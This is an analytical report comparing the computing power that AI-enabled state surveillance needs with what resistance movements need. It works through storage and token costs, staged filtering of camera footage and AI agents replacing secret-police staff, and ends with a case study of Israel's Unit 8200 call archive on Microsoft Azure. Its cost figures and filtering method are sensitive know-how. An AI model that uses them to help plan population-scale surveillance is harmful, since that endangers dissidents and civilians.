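# How much computing power political entrenchment needs, and how much resistance needs

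## What is being compared

Governments have long used surveillance, censorship and punishment to stay in power, and their opponents have looked for ways around all three. Artificial intelligence (AI) changes how much of this work either side can do with a given number of people. For example, a state may want to read every message that people in its country send, while its opponents want to send messages it cannot read. The question is which side needs more computing power, and whether either needs the best AI that exists.

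Entrenchment here means a ruler or regime securing its hold on power so firmly that ordinary means of removal stop working. Resistance means everything opponents do to keep removal possible: evading surveillance, communicating, organising, and defending their devices and networks. Both terms apply to democracies as well as dictatorships. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six AI systems run by authorities in countries ranging from the United States and the Netherlands to Russia and China. It finds the same enabling features, such as pooled administrative records and human checks that nobody takes seriously, in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations.

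### The units

Compute is processing capacity, which can be measured in operations, chips or the money spent on chips. A phone uses compute when it exports a video. The basic unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to the vocabulary, defines as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Adding 4.50 to 19.99 takes one FLOP. Training AI systems takes so many that Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) counts them in petaFLOP, each of which is a thousand million million FLOP. Storage is the room to keep data, such as the photos on a phone.

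Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Meet at the bridge at six" is six or seven tokens.

Training builds a model once. Developers run enormous amounts of text and images through it and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the first and most compute-intensive stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Inference is each later use of the finished model, such as, in the report's example, when a person asks an AI system to plan a trip. Such a request uses only a tiny fraction of the hardware that training does.

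A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. The newest model offered through a paid chatbot subscription is usually a frontier model, and it runs on the company's own machines, so the company can refuse a customer access. Frontier compute is the largest chip clusters, where developers train and run such models. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it, and the developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

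### How many chips, and how good a model

Arguments about AI and repression often conflate the number of chips a task needs with how capable a model it needs. A task can need a huge number of chips but only a very simple model, or the reverse.

Some invented figures for the opening case make this plain. Suppose that 50 million people each send 40 messages a day and that a message averages 25 tokens. Then the state has to read

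50 million × 40 × 25 = 50 billion tokens a day.

In English, at about four bytes a token, a day's messages take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. A year's worth fits on a few large hard drives. The state could process the messages with an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, which can run on one gaming card. A model of the standard design performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a day's messages take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. If a data-centre chip performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, about 115 chips can process the whole country's messages as fast as they are sent.

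That figure understates the computing power the state would need, because to make sense of twenty words the model also needs an instruction and some of the surrounding conversation. If these bring each reading to 500 tokens, the load rises twentyfold, to a trillion tokens a day and around 2,300 chips. Photos, voice notes and busy hours would push it higher. Even so, the commercial market already handles far more. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* puts the traffic of Fireworks, a single company that hosts open models, at over 40 trillion tokens a day.

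This kind of work is bulk inference, which means running a modest model a very large number of times. It needs many chips but not a frontier model. Much of the demand for it comes from material that governments hold but never look at. FinCEN, the financial-crime unit of the US Treasury, receives roughly 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them, according to *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, an episode of the Complex Systems podcast. There were too few people to read them. If each report is 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, a year's reports come to 8 billion tokens, less than four hours of the lighter message load.

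A model's capability is separate from the number of copies a state can run. Suppose an organiser writes "bring the cake at six", and "cake" means a banner. If a modest model can't detect that meaning, running more copies on extra chips will process messages faster but still miss it. The state would need a better model, more context, or an informer who knows what "cake" means.

The boundary is unclear in one place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after the main training run and from letting models work longer on each problem. More chips at the time of use can therefore add some capability. But a state checking two billion messages doesn't need a model to work for long on each one. It can check them all with a method that uses little computing power and pass only the flagged messages to a model that uses more, which is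 called staged filtering.

People confuse training compute with inference compute partly because the same companies pay for both, in similar amounts. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, used a claim by OpenAI's chief executive that the company was then generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models of that time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference. Training a model therefore took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens, close to the year's 36 trillion. Those volumes are long out of date, but it is still true that when a government downloads a published model, somebody else has paid for the training.

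### Three claims to test

One claim is that repression needs frontier AI, and the argument for it starts with labour. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post on the computer-science blog Windows on Theory, says that past regimes needed a large, obedient bureaucracy to spy on their citizens. In East Germany, one per cent of the population served as informants, on top of the full-time staff of the Stasi, the secret police. In the imaginary country above, that would be half a million people, any of whom might leak, shirk or change sides. An AI bureaucracy would instead obey whoever controlled the models' training or instructions. The more of an official's judgement a machine has to replace, the more capable it presumably has to be. The computer scientist David Bader says that "Frontier AI fundamentally changes the surveillance calculus" in Nazzaro (2026), *Anthropic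 clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, a report on the dispute over how far the US military could use Anthropic's models for surveillance.

The labour argument shows that AI matters to repression, but not yet that having the best AI matters. Showing that would require finding a task that a regime needs done and that frontier models do well but last year's models do badly.

The opposite claim is that repression needs little computing power and therefore doesn't require control of frontier compute. In *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that processing footage from 100 million American cameras would cost $30 billion a year, and that the cost is falling. He argues that refusals by the leading companies would only delay repression, because he expects open models to match earlier frontier models by 2027 or 2028,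 and a government can always choose a more permissive vendor.

The amount of time depends on the capability lag, the interval between a frontier model reaching some level and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, gives four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on those with private questions. The longer figure deserves more weight here, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and a regime's files do not resemble a public test. Hardware is hardly an obstacle for small models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models equal to the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier, but likewise warned that small open models are more likely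 to be tuned to the tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

All of this supports the claim only if surveillance tasks don't get harder over time. Spotting a banned slogan will be no harder next year than it is now, so a state using a model that lags the frontier would just be able to do it later. But opponents change their code words and tools, and they can download open models too. If this keeps making the state's task harder, a lagging model might always fall a little short of what the state wants. Much of the disagreement is about which surveillance tasks will keep getting harder.

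The remaining claim is that control of the frontier matters mainly for denial of rival capability, which means using control of chips or models to stop others from building or running comparable AI. This is feasible because few can afford frontier training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026), an entrepreneur's essay, puts the all-in cost of a new version in the billions and says universities have essentially no access to state-of-the-art systems. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts the 1970s, when computers shrank and spread, with today's AI systems, which are growing and run in ever larger data centres. Whoever controls those centres, or their chip supply, can withhold the computing power that frontier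 AI needs. It would be much harder to withhold the couple of thousand chips that read messages in the example.

The rivals could be foreign states, companies or domestic factions. A government might therefore gain a great deal from having frontier models and denying them to rivals, without using them on its own citizens. This fits well with the view that surveillance needs little computing power, but badly with the view that repression needs frontier models, since those models would then serve repression directly and denying them to rivals would be a side benefit. The answer could also be different for reading messages than for replacing officials.

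### Why the ratio does not settle who wins

The state could still win even if exact measurements showed that it needs a million times as much compute as its opponents.

In the opening case the opponents need encryption, which turns a message into a form that only someone with the right key can read. An ordinary phone does this instantly, without AI. A bigger cluster does not help the state break sound encryption. But the state can collect metadata, the record of who wrote to whom and when. It can also order a company to hand over what it stores, or take the phone at a checkpoint and demand the passcode. Barez, Friend and colleagues write in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* that authoritarian actors already have a "power surplus" over those who resist them. They still favour technical defences, but concede that encryption alone does not stop coercion at the endpoint, such as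 a rule that forces people to install cameras.

Much of that surplus comes from law. According to Barez and colleagues, India's Central Monitoring System lets the government tap communications without going through service providers, so citizens cannot tell when it has done so. They also cite bulk-interception laws in Britain and France. Opponents have no similar legal right to read the government's messages. Budgets are just as unequal. A government can absorb the cost of 2,300 chips in a ministry's budget without anyone noticing, while most protest movements could not buy fifty.

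The state also doesn't have to read everything to get results. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* argues that surveillance works partly through fear, because people who expect to be watched censor themselves and conform. Some of the bluntest methods involve no AI, such as the internet shutdowns and bans on news and social media platforms that Sania and colleagues mention.

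The ratio can also mislead in the other direction. If the filter in the example wrongly flags one message in a thousand, it produces two million false alarms a day. As long as people do the policing, they still have to decide which flagged messages to act on, which can take a lot of work even if reading the messages takes little computing power.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Cost calculations show what a state could afford under given assumptions. Leaked documents and procurement records show what states bought and ran, but only in cases that became public. Sania and colleagues, who used public material to study covert systems, acknowledge the gaps this leaves. Controlled tests show how capable a model must be to do a task under the test's conditions. Statistical studies can test whether places with more AI surveillance see less unrest, but governments tend to put cameras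 where they already expect trouble, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Theory shows what follows if its assumptions hold.

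## Cost calculations for watching a population and for resisting

A state that wants to watch everyone has to store and analyze the data it collects. Storage was the larger expense fifteen years ago, but analysis now costs more, at least for video.

### Storage

In *Recording Everything* (2011), the electrical engineer John Villasenor predicted that within a few years, authoritarian governments would be able to afford to record nearly everything people said or did inside their borders. Some already kept large archives of phone calls, and Villasenor calculated what a complete archive would cost.

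He assumed that each person spends an hour a day on the phone and that compression reduces the sound to 20,000 bits a second. A year of one person's calls then takes up

20,000 bits × 3,600 seconds × 365 days ÷ 8 = 3.3 gigabytes.

Syria had 15 million people over the age of 14, so its calls came to about 50,000 terabytes a year (a terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes). Disks cost about $50 a terabyte in 2011, so storing a year of calls would have cost about $2.5 million. Locations take up far less space, so a government could store the position of 50 million people every five minutes for a year on disks costing under $3,000.

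Video takes up far more space. The Chinese city of Chongqing was planning up to 500,000 cameras for its 12 million people. At three million bits a second, each camera would produce 11.8 terabytes a year, and the whole network would produce 5.9 million. The disks would have cost about $300 million a year, which Villasenor considered prohibitive. But disk prices had fallen tenfold roughly every four years for three decades, and he assumed they would keep falling at that rate. He forecast that by 2020 it would cost $3 million to store a year of Chongqing's video and $25,000 to store a year of Syria's calls.

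The forecast of $3 million for 5.9 million terabytes works out to about $0.50 a terabyte, and disk prices never came close to that. In 2020 large hard disks sold for very roughly $20 a terabyte, about forty times as much. The calculations here also use $20 for 2026, which is a round assumption, not a market quotation. Each $1 change in the price per terabyte changes Chongqing's annual cost by $5.9 million.

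| What the state stores | At the 2011 price ($50 a terabyte) | At the price forecast for 2020 ($0.50) | At $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria's phone calls, one year | $2.5 million | $25,000 | $1 million |
| Chongqing's video, one year | $300 million | $3 million | $118 million |
| Chongqing's video, latest 30 days only | $24 million | $240,000 | $9.7 million |

The failed forecast makes no practical difference for phone calls, because any government can afford a million dollars. It matters for video, because Chongqing would pay about $10 per resident every year for disks alone, rather than the 25 cents Villasenor expected.

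The city can reduce this cost by deleting old footage. If the network overwrites footage after 30 days, the city buys $9.7 million of disks once and reuses them each month. If the disks last five years, they cost about $2 million a year, which is less than even the forecast that proved too low. The city could also permanently keep the one per cent of footage that interests it for another $1.2 million a year.

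Deleting video after 30 days removes only part of the power that worried Villasenor most. He called a complete archive a "time machine" because when police arrest a demonstrator they have never heard of, they can go back through years of that person's calls, car journeys and meetings. Deletion limits the video they can search to the past month. But the state has no financial reason to delete call or location records, so it can still look up where a phone was three years ago and whom its owner called.

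A state can also use compute to save storage. An hour of speech takes up nine megabytes as sound but only about 50 kilobytes as a transcript. A list of number plates likewise takes up a small fraction of the space of the camera images it came from. The imaginary country in the previous section produces 73 terabytes of messages a year, which fit on about $1,500 of disk. Text takes up so little space that the state can even keep encrypted messages until it seizes a phone or someone finds a flaw in the code. Villasenor expected dissidents to speak less frankly, even over encrypted channels, once they knew this.

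### Video

Nobody learns anything from footage that sits on a disk. Dwarkesh Patel's March 2026 estimate of $30 billion a year for having a model look at it, in *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI*, assumes one frame every ten seconds from each of the 100 million American cameras, 1,000 tokens a frame, and an open model that charges ten cents per million tokens of input. There are 3.15 million ten-second intervals in a year, so

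100 million × 3.15 million × 1,000 = 3.15 × 10¹⁷ tokens,

which costs $31.5 billion before rounding. He priced only what goes into the model. If the model also writes a 50-token note on each frame, and output costs four times as much as input, the bill rises by a fifth.

The same job can be expressed in chips. Suppose that the model uses four billion weights for each token. (Many recent models contain far more weights than they use on any one token.) At two operations per weight, the year's work is

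3.15 × 10¹⁷ × 4 × 10⁹ × 2 = 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

A data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 200,000 years to process one year of footage, so 200,000 such chips could keep up with the cameras. At the slower speed used in the previous section for reading messages, about 270,000 chips would be needed.

That would be a very large installation, but not one of the largest. Capacity is usually measured in H100s, after an Nvidia chip that could plausibly sustain the speed assumed here. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Watching every camera in the United States would take 13 per cent of that. Broadcom, which supplies AI chips known as TPUs, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so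 the cameras would need about nine days of its output. A state without access to the best chips would find this harder. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of Colossus 2. That is about 105,000 H100s, enough to look at each American camera about every 19 seconds.

The dollar figure and the chip figure are inconsistent. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Colossus 2 is about that size. With the building cost spread over five years, thirteen per cent of such a centre would cost about $1.1 billion a year, and Patel's figure is nearly thirty times that. At ten cents per million tokens, each of the 200,000 chips would bring in $158,000 a year, which is several times what a chip costs.

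Part of the gap must come from the seller's margin and idle chips, and the rest probably comes from the size of the model. If the model used 30 billion weights for each token, like the message-reading model in the previous section, the cameras would need 1.5 million chips, which is all of Colossus 2 and would cost around $8.5 billion a year. So a government with its own data centres might pay between $1 billion and $9 billion, while as an ordinary customer it would pay closer to $30 billion.

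No sensible government would pay either, because most frames show an empty car park. Staged filtering would spare the model most of them. If the cheap check takes *c₁* operations, the language model takes *c₂*, and a share *p* of the frames gets through, the average work per frame is

*c₁* + *p* × *c₂*.

The four-billion-weight model takes 8,000 billion operations to read a frame. A small detector that only finds people and vehicles might take 10 billion. If the detector discards 99 per cent of frames, the average falls to 10 + 80 = 90 billion operations per frame, and the job needs about 2,200 chips instead of 200,000. At Patel's token price, the language model's share of the cost falls to $315 million a year. Discarding 99.9 per cent would bring the total down to about 450 chips. Stricter filtering could save at most another 200 or so, because the detector needs 250 chips however few frames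 it passes on.

The saving depends on the state knowing in advance what it wants to find. A detector that looks for people can discard nearly all the footage from a warehouse at night, but almost none from a railway station at noon. To discard 99 per cent of the station footage, it would need a narrower rule, such as "a group of more than twenty" or "a face on this list". It would then discard frames showing an organiser who comes alone and is on no list, so the better model at the second stage would never process them. Running a good model on all the footage would catch people the state doesn't yet suspect, but that costs billions.

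### Messages and officials

Reading what people write costs almost nothing by comparison. Take 100 million people who each send 50 messages of 30 tokens a day:

100 million × 50 × 30 × 365 = 5.5 × 10¹³ tokens a year.

At ten cents per million tokens, this costs about $5.5 million, less than a five-thousandth of the camera bill. Around 35 chips running the four-billion-weight model could do it. If each reading takes 500 tokens, to allow for instructions and context, the cost rises to about $91 million. An hour of phone conversation is about 12,000 tokens, so reading a year of everyone's transcribed calls would cost about $44 million, plus the cost of transcribing them.

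These estimates cover only the reading. The Stasi's officers also kept files, compared reports, decided whom to investigate and ran informants. To estimate the cost of machines for the desk work, suppose that the Stasi had 90,000 full-time staff, close to the usual figure for 1989. The blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) models a full-time AI agent, a system that works through a task step by step and uses software tools. The agent writes 100 tokens a second for 160 hours a month, which is 57.6 million tokens a month or about 690 million a year.

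Ninety thousand of these agents write 6.2 × 10¹³ tokens a year, slightly more than the 100 million people's messages contain. If a cheap open model is good enough, at an assumed $1 per million output tokens, the agents cost $62 million a year. If the work needs a much more capable model, at an assumed $10, they cost $620 million, or about $6,900 each. Ninety thousand human officers would cost $1.8 billion a year if each earned $20,000.

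This calculation probably underestimates what the agents cost. The blog post treats the text they read as nearly free, because a system working on one long task can reuse the processing it has already done. An agent that opens new files all day can't reuse much. If it reads ten new tokens for each one it writes, and input costs a fifth as much as output per token, its cost triples. At the higher price, the agents then cost slightly more than the officers.

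Chips are not the obstacle here either. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* uses a figure of seven million digital workers, nearly eighty times the staff of the Stasi. East Germany had only about 16 million people, so a country of 100 million would need some 550,000 agents to match the Stasi's density of officers. They would cost $380 million a year with the cheap model or $3.8 billion with the capable one, before any tripling.

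The choice of model matters much more for replacing officials than for reading messages. A tenfold increase in token price raises the cost of reading messages from $5.5 million to $55 million, and neither figure would deter a large state. For the agents in the larger country, the same tenfold increase adds more than $3 billion. Even the capable agents could not meet an informant in person or search a flat.

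### What organisers pay

Suppose that a movement has 10,000 organisers and that each of them uses 100,000 tokens a day. That is generous. It amounts to about 75,000 words, enough to translate a stack of leaflets, summarise the day's news and get help with the settings on a phone. Over a year,

10,000 × 100,000 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹¹ tokens,

which at ten cents per million costs $36,500, or $3.65 per organiser. One data-centre chip could do all of it and be idle three-quarters of the time.

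If a movement worries that an AI company could hand its questions to the police, it can run an open model on its own machines. If every hundred organisers share a $2,500 gaming card, 10,000 organisers need a hundred cards, or $250,000 in total. That is a lot of money for a protest movement, though a few hundred donors could raise it. A frontier model at $10 per million tokens would cost them $3.65 million a year, and they would have to trust its owner.

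At the same token price, reading the whole population's messages costs 150 times as much as the organisers' use, and looking at every camera frame costs about 860,000 times as much. The two sides' costs grow for different reasons. The state's bill is roughly

population × data per person × price per token,

and the movement's bill is

members × use per member × price per token.

The state has to pay to monitor everyone because it does not know who the organisers are, and its costs rise with the number of messages and cameras. The movement pays only for its own members, but it spends $3.65 on each, while the state spends five and a half cents for each person whose messages it reads. If the movement grew to 1.5 million members, all using AI at the same rate, it would spend more than the state does on reading messages.

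The price per token appears in both formulas, so a fall in prices doesn't change the ratio between the two sides' costs, but it still helps the state more. A tenfold fall would cut the organisers' bill from $36,500 to $3,650, which wouldn't change what they can do. It would also cut the camera bill from $30 billion, which no finance ministry would approve, to $3 billion, which one might.

### How fast the bills fall

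How soon that happens depends on how fast the price of AI falls. Patel says that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper each year, which would reduce the camera bill to $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. He suggests that by 2030 watching the whole country might cost less than remodelling the White House.

Some of the evidence supports him. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, note that this is six times faster than the fall in the price of computing, so most of it must come from better models and software or from thinner margins. Epoch AI's other estimates are a little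 lower or less definite. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold over the two years to March 2025. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly five to ten times a year.

These averages hide the fact that a new capability gets cheaper very quickly at first and more slowly later. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports from the Epoch AI study that costs fall by about 66 per cent a quarter when a capability is new and by 32 per cent after two years, or by factors of 75 and 4.7 over a full year. *The Price of Progress* shows the same pattern on a test of graduate-level science questions, where the price of models in the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year but the price of those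 in the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. This matters for surveillance because describing a camera frame is an old and modest skill, so the steep fall in its price has already happened.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, is more sceptical. He matched some 21,000 posted prices to a scale of model capability built from public test scores. For models of equal quality, the price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, a factor of only 1.7, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 59 per cent. He found no fall in the first seven months of 2026.

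Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Roodman tracked the cheapest model that passes a fixed mark, which is the one a thrifty government would buy. Zhu also found that the lowest price per token fell by about 37 per cent a year among models above the middle of the range in January 2025, and by about 57 per cent a year among those above the cutoff for the top quarter. Even the faster decline, a factor of about 2.3 a year, is far from a factor of 13.

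Part of the remaining difference comes from how many tokens a model needs. Roodman measures the cost of reaching a given test score, which newer models often do with much less written reasoning. On one hard mathematics test, Epoch AI found that a model from April 2025 needed 43 million tokens to reach a score that a model from December 2025 reached with five million. The cost fell only about threefold because the newer model's price per token was higher. A camera system gains little from shorter reasoning because nearly all of its tokens come from the picture. Its cost should therefore follow the price per token more closely than the price per test score. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish any decline, but his data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier and so could not test Epoch AI's result.

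The next table applies each rate to the $31.5 billion camera bill of March 2026.

| Rate of fall | Factor a year | Bill in March 2028 | Bill in March 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman, average over five tests | 13 | $190 million | $1.1 million |
| Patel | 10 | $315 million | $3.2 million |
| *The Price of Progress*, low end of its main range | 5 | $1.3 billion | $50 million |
| Hindustan Times, capabilities two years old | 4.7 | $1.4 billion | $66 million |
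| *The Price of Progress*, least capable models | 1.7 | $11 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Zhu, price per token at equal quality | 1.7 | $11 billion | $4 billion |

For the modest models that cameras need, a factor between two and five looks more likely than ten. That would put the cost between $1.3 billion and $8 billion in 2028. If so, Patel is right about the direction but probably too early by a year or more. The 2030 column deserves little confidence. Villasenor based his forecast on thirty years of disk prices, and it was still off by a factor of forty after nine years, while the series used here cover three or four years at most.

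The government also has to keep changing models to get the lower price. Zhu found that the posted prices of existing models fell by only about 7 per cent a year, and that nearly all of the improvement came with new models. An agency that spent two years getting a system approved and then kept it would keep paying roughly the old price. If it owned its chips, it could still replace them with better ones. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023.

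Filtering matters more than any of these trends. A detector that discards 99 per cent of frames cuts the language model's cost a hundredfold today, as much as two years of price falls at Patel's rate.

If a task needs the best model available, its price rises over time. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running frontier models on its tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, raises the same concern about agents, which can complete longer tasks each year but may also cost more to run. A government that wanted its half-million artificial officers to be as capable as possible could pay more for them each year, even as the cost of reading messages fell.

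### What the sums leave out

A government has to collect images and messages before it can analyze them. Most of the 100 million American cameras are on private houses, shops and offices, so the government would need a law, a contract or a break-in to get the pictures. If each camera sent one 100-kilobyte frame every ten seconds, together they would send a terabyte every second, and the disks to store a year of frames would cost about $630 million. A state that builds its own network also has to buy the cameras. If each costs $1,000 installed, Chongqing's would cost $500 million, which is more than the cost of the disks needed to store everything they record in four years. Encryption remains the obstacle to collecting messages, however cheap it becomes to read them.

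Someone then has to link the records. A face in a frame, a phone number and a bank account are useful to the police only once they know that all three belong to the same person. This is hard to establish because people change numbers, share phones and share names with relatives. Villasenor acknowledged that an archive needs far more than disks, but expected governments to adopt the tools that companies were building to search their own data. He may well be right about the software, but it doesn't correct the errors in a ministry's records.

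Checking flagged messages costs money too. If a system reading 100 million people's messages flags one person in 10,000 each day, rightly or wrongly, and each flag takes one officer a day to check, the checking takes 10,000 officer-days every day of the year. Allowing for weekends and holidays, the police would need about 16,000 officers. At $20,000 each, they would cost some $320 million a year. The reading that produced the flags cost $5.5 million. To save on officers, the state could raise the threshold for flagging and miss more of the people it is looking for, or let the machine decide and punish more people who were wrongly flagged.

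The organisers' $36,500 leaves out an even larger share of their costs. It doesn't cover phones, training, meeting places or volunteers' time, and one lawyer to defend people who are arrested could cost more than the whole movement's tokens.

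## Surveillance and automated enforcement in use

The best-documented archive of a population's phone calls belongs to the Israeli military. The disks for such an archive are cheap, but the military rented storage from an American company at considerable expense.

### The archive of Palestinian calls

Unit 8200 is Israel's military surveillance agency, comparable to the US National Security Agency. Israel controls the Palestinian phone networks, so the unit could intercept calls long before it had the archive, but it had to choose its targets first. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that the unit's own servers held the calls of tens of thousands of people it classed as suspects. In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive to discuss moving its data to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The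 archive began operating in 2022. Officers could then play back the calls of people nobody had been interested in when the calls were made, which is what Villasenor had meant by a time machine.

Public knowledge of this comes from leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, part of the same joint investigation, reports that Microsoft's Dutch data centres held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of the data may have belonged to other units. In a later Guardian article, which the Irish Examiner republished as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, sources put the calls alone at up to 8,000 terabytes.

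The first pair of figures gives the storage for each hour of sound:

11,500 terabytes ÷ 200 million hours = 57.5 megabytes an hour.

That is 128,000 bits a second, a common setting for music files and more than six times what Villasenor assumed for speech. So the figure of 200 million hours was probably calculated from the disk space, using a standard file size, and not by counting recordings. At Villasenor's rate, the same disks would hold about 1.3 billion hours.

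Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit usually keeps calls for about a month and can keep them longer. Its slogan for the project was "a million calls an hour". If calls average two minutes, which is a guess, a month at that pace comes to 24 million hours, or about 1,400 terabytes at the higher sound quality. Calls would have to average nearly twelve minutes to fill 8,000 terabytes in a month. It seems more likely that the unit keeps many calls for much longer than a month, or that the total includes spare copies and other material.

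The unit's own servers were not enough, but that doesn't mean it was unable to buy more. All 11,500 terabytes would fit on 575 disks of 20 terabytes each, which would cost $230,000 at $20 a terabyte. Servers, spare copies, electricity and guards might multiply that by ten. Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, and one source told +972 Magazine that moving the data to Microsoft cost significantly more than buying servers and processors would have. Sariel had written a book urging intelligence agencies to move to the cloud, and former colleagues said he had sold the idea internally and won a huge budget for it. Renting also let the unit expand without building anything, and its leaders hoped to expand tenfold.

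The Guardian's sources mentioned a shortage of computing power as well as storage. Storing recordings takes almost no computing, but searching a million of them requires transcribing them first. An Associated Press article carried by Fortune reported that the military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process what it collected through mass surveillance. A million two-minute calls an hour produce about 33,000 hours of audio. If one data-centre chip can transcribe speech a hundred times faster than people talk, about 330 chips could keep up. Two or three more could run the four-billion-weight model from the earlier calculations on the transcripts. Busy hours and poor call quality would raise the number of chips needed, but it would have to rise several hundredfold to approach the size of a frontier cluster.

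An older system, which the unit calls "noisy message", needs even less computing power. It scans text messages between Palestinians in the West Bank for suspicious words and gives each message a risk rating.

It is much harder to establish how well this surveillance works than how much storage it uses. Several officers insisted that the archive had prevented attacks. Others said that colleagues searched it for blackmail material, or for a pretext to arrest someone when they had no reason to, and three sources said it had helped to prepare airstrikes. None of them gave figures that an outsider could check. The archive had been running for at least nine months when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, and it produced no warning that prevented the attack. That failure is widely known, but if a machine mistranscribes a sentence and a man spends six months in detention as a result, there may be no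 record that the transcript was wrong.

### Microsoft's withdrawal

The investigation appeared on 6 August 2025. The Israeli military responded that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 August that it had hired a law firm to review the allegations, and noted that its standard terms prohibit storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

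On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The company had disabled the subscriptions in question. Its reviewers read Microsoft's own accounts, emails and internal documents but did not open the customer's files, so they could not independently confirm what the recordings contained.

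By then most of the archive was probably gone. According to the Irish Examiner, Unit 8200 appears to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. A single 100-gigabit link, which is ordinary equipment between data centres, can carry 8,000 terabytes in about a week. Microsoft's closing report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, cites only press coverage for the data's destination.

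The withdrawal did cut off Israel's access to some recordings. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* described filings in the American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the Hamas attack. According to the filings, a representative of the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to reach the original recordings of the man's calls since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked access. Earlier reports had described extra backups, and the FBI still has copies of six recordings. This is one small outlet's account of one case, so it is not enough to tell how much else Israel lost.

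Lawfare calls this supplier power a "kill switch" and argues that technology companies can now limit state surveillance in practice. But here the cutoff came seven weeks after the exposure, and the customer made use of that time. Microsoft also still sells software, cloud services and AI translation to the ministry. A government can also protect itself through its contract. Under Project Nimbus, a 2021 agreement worth billions of dollars, Amazon and Google supply cloud services to Israeli government and military bodies. The two companies may not restrict or suspend Israel's access even if Israel breaks their terms of use, according to 444's *Guardian* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the newspaper's reporting.

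The archive depended on storage and on a supplier willing to provide it, but a state can avoid the second dependence by buying its own disks. The archive started in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and none of the reporting credits a frontier model with making it possible. Frontier models may have contributed later, because Azure also sells OpenAI's models, and the Associated Press found that the military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after October 2023. It is unclear how much of that increase was related to the calls.

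Outsiders know this because an American company kept minutes of its meetings and people in two organisations were willing to talk. An agency that keeps its recordings on its own servers, in a country where journalists cannot work freely, produces no such documents. The Israeli case may therefore be unusual in relying on a foreign cloud, and it would be a mistake to assume that other states do too.

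### Faces and cameras

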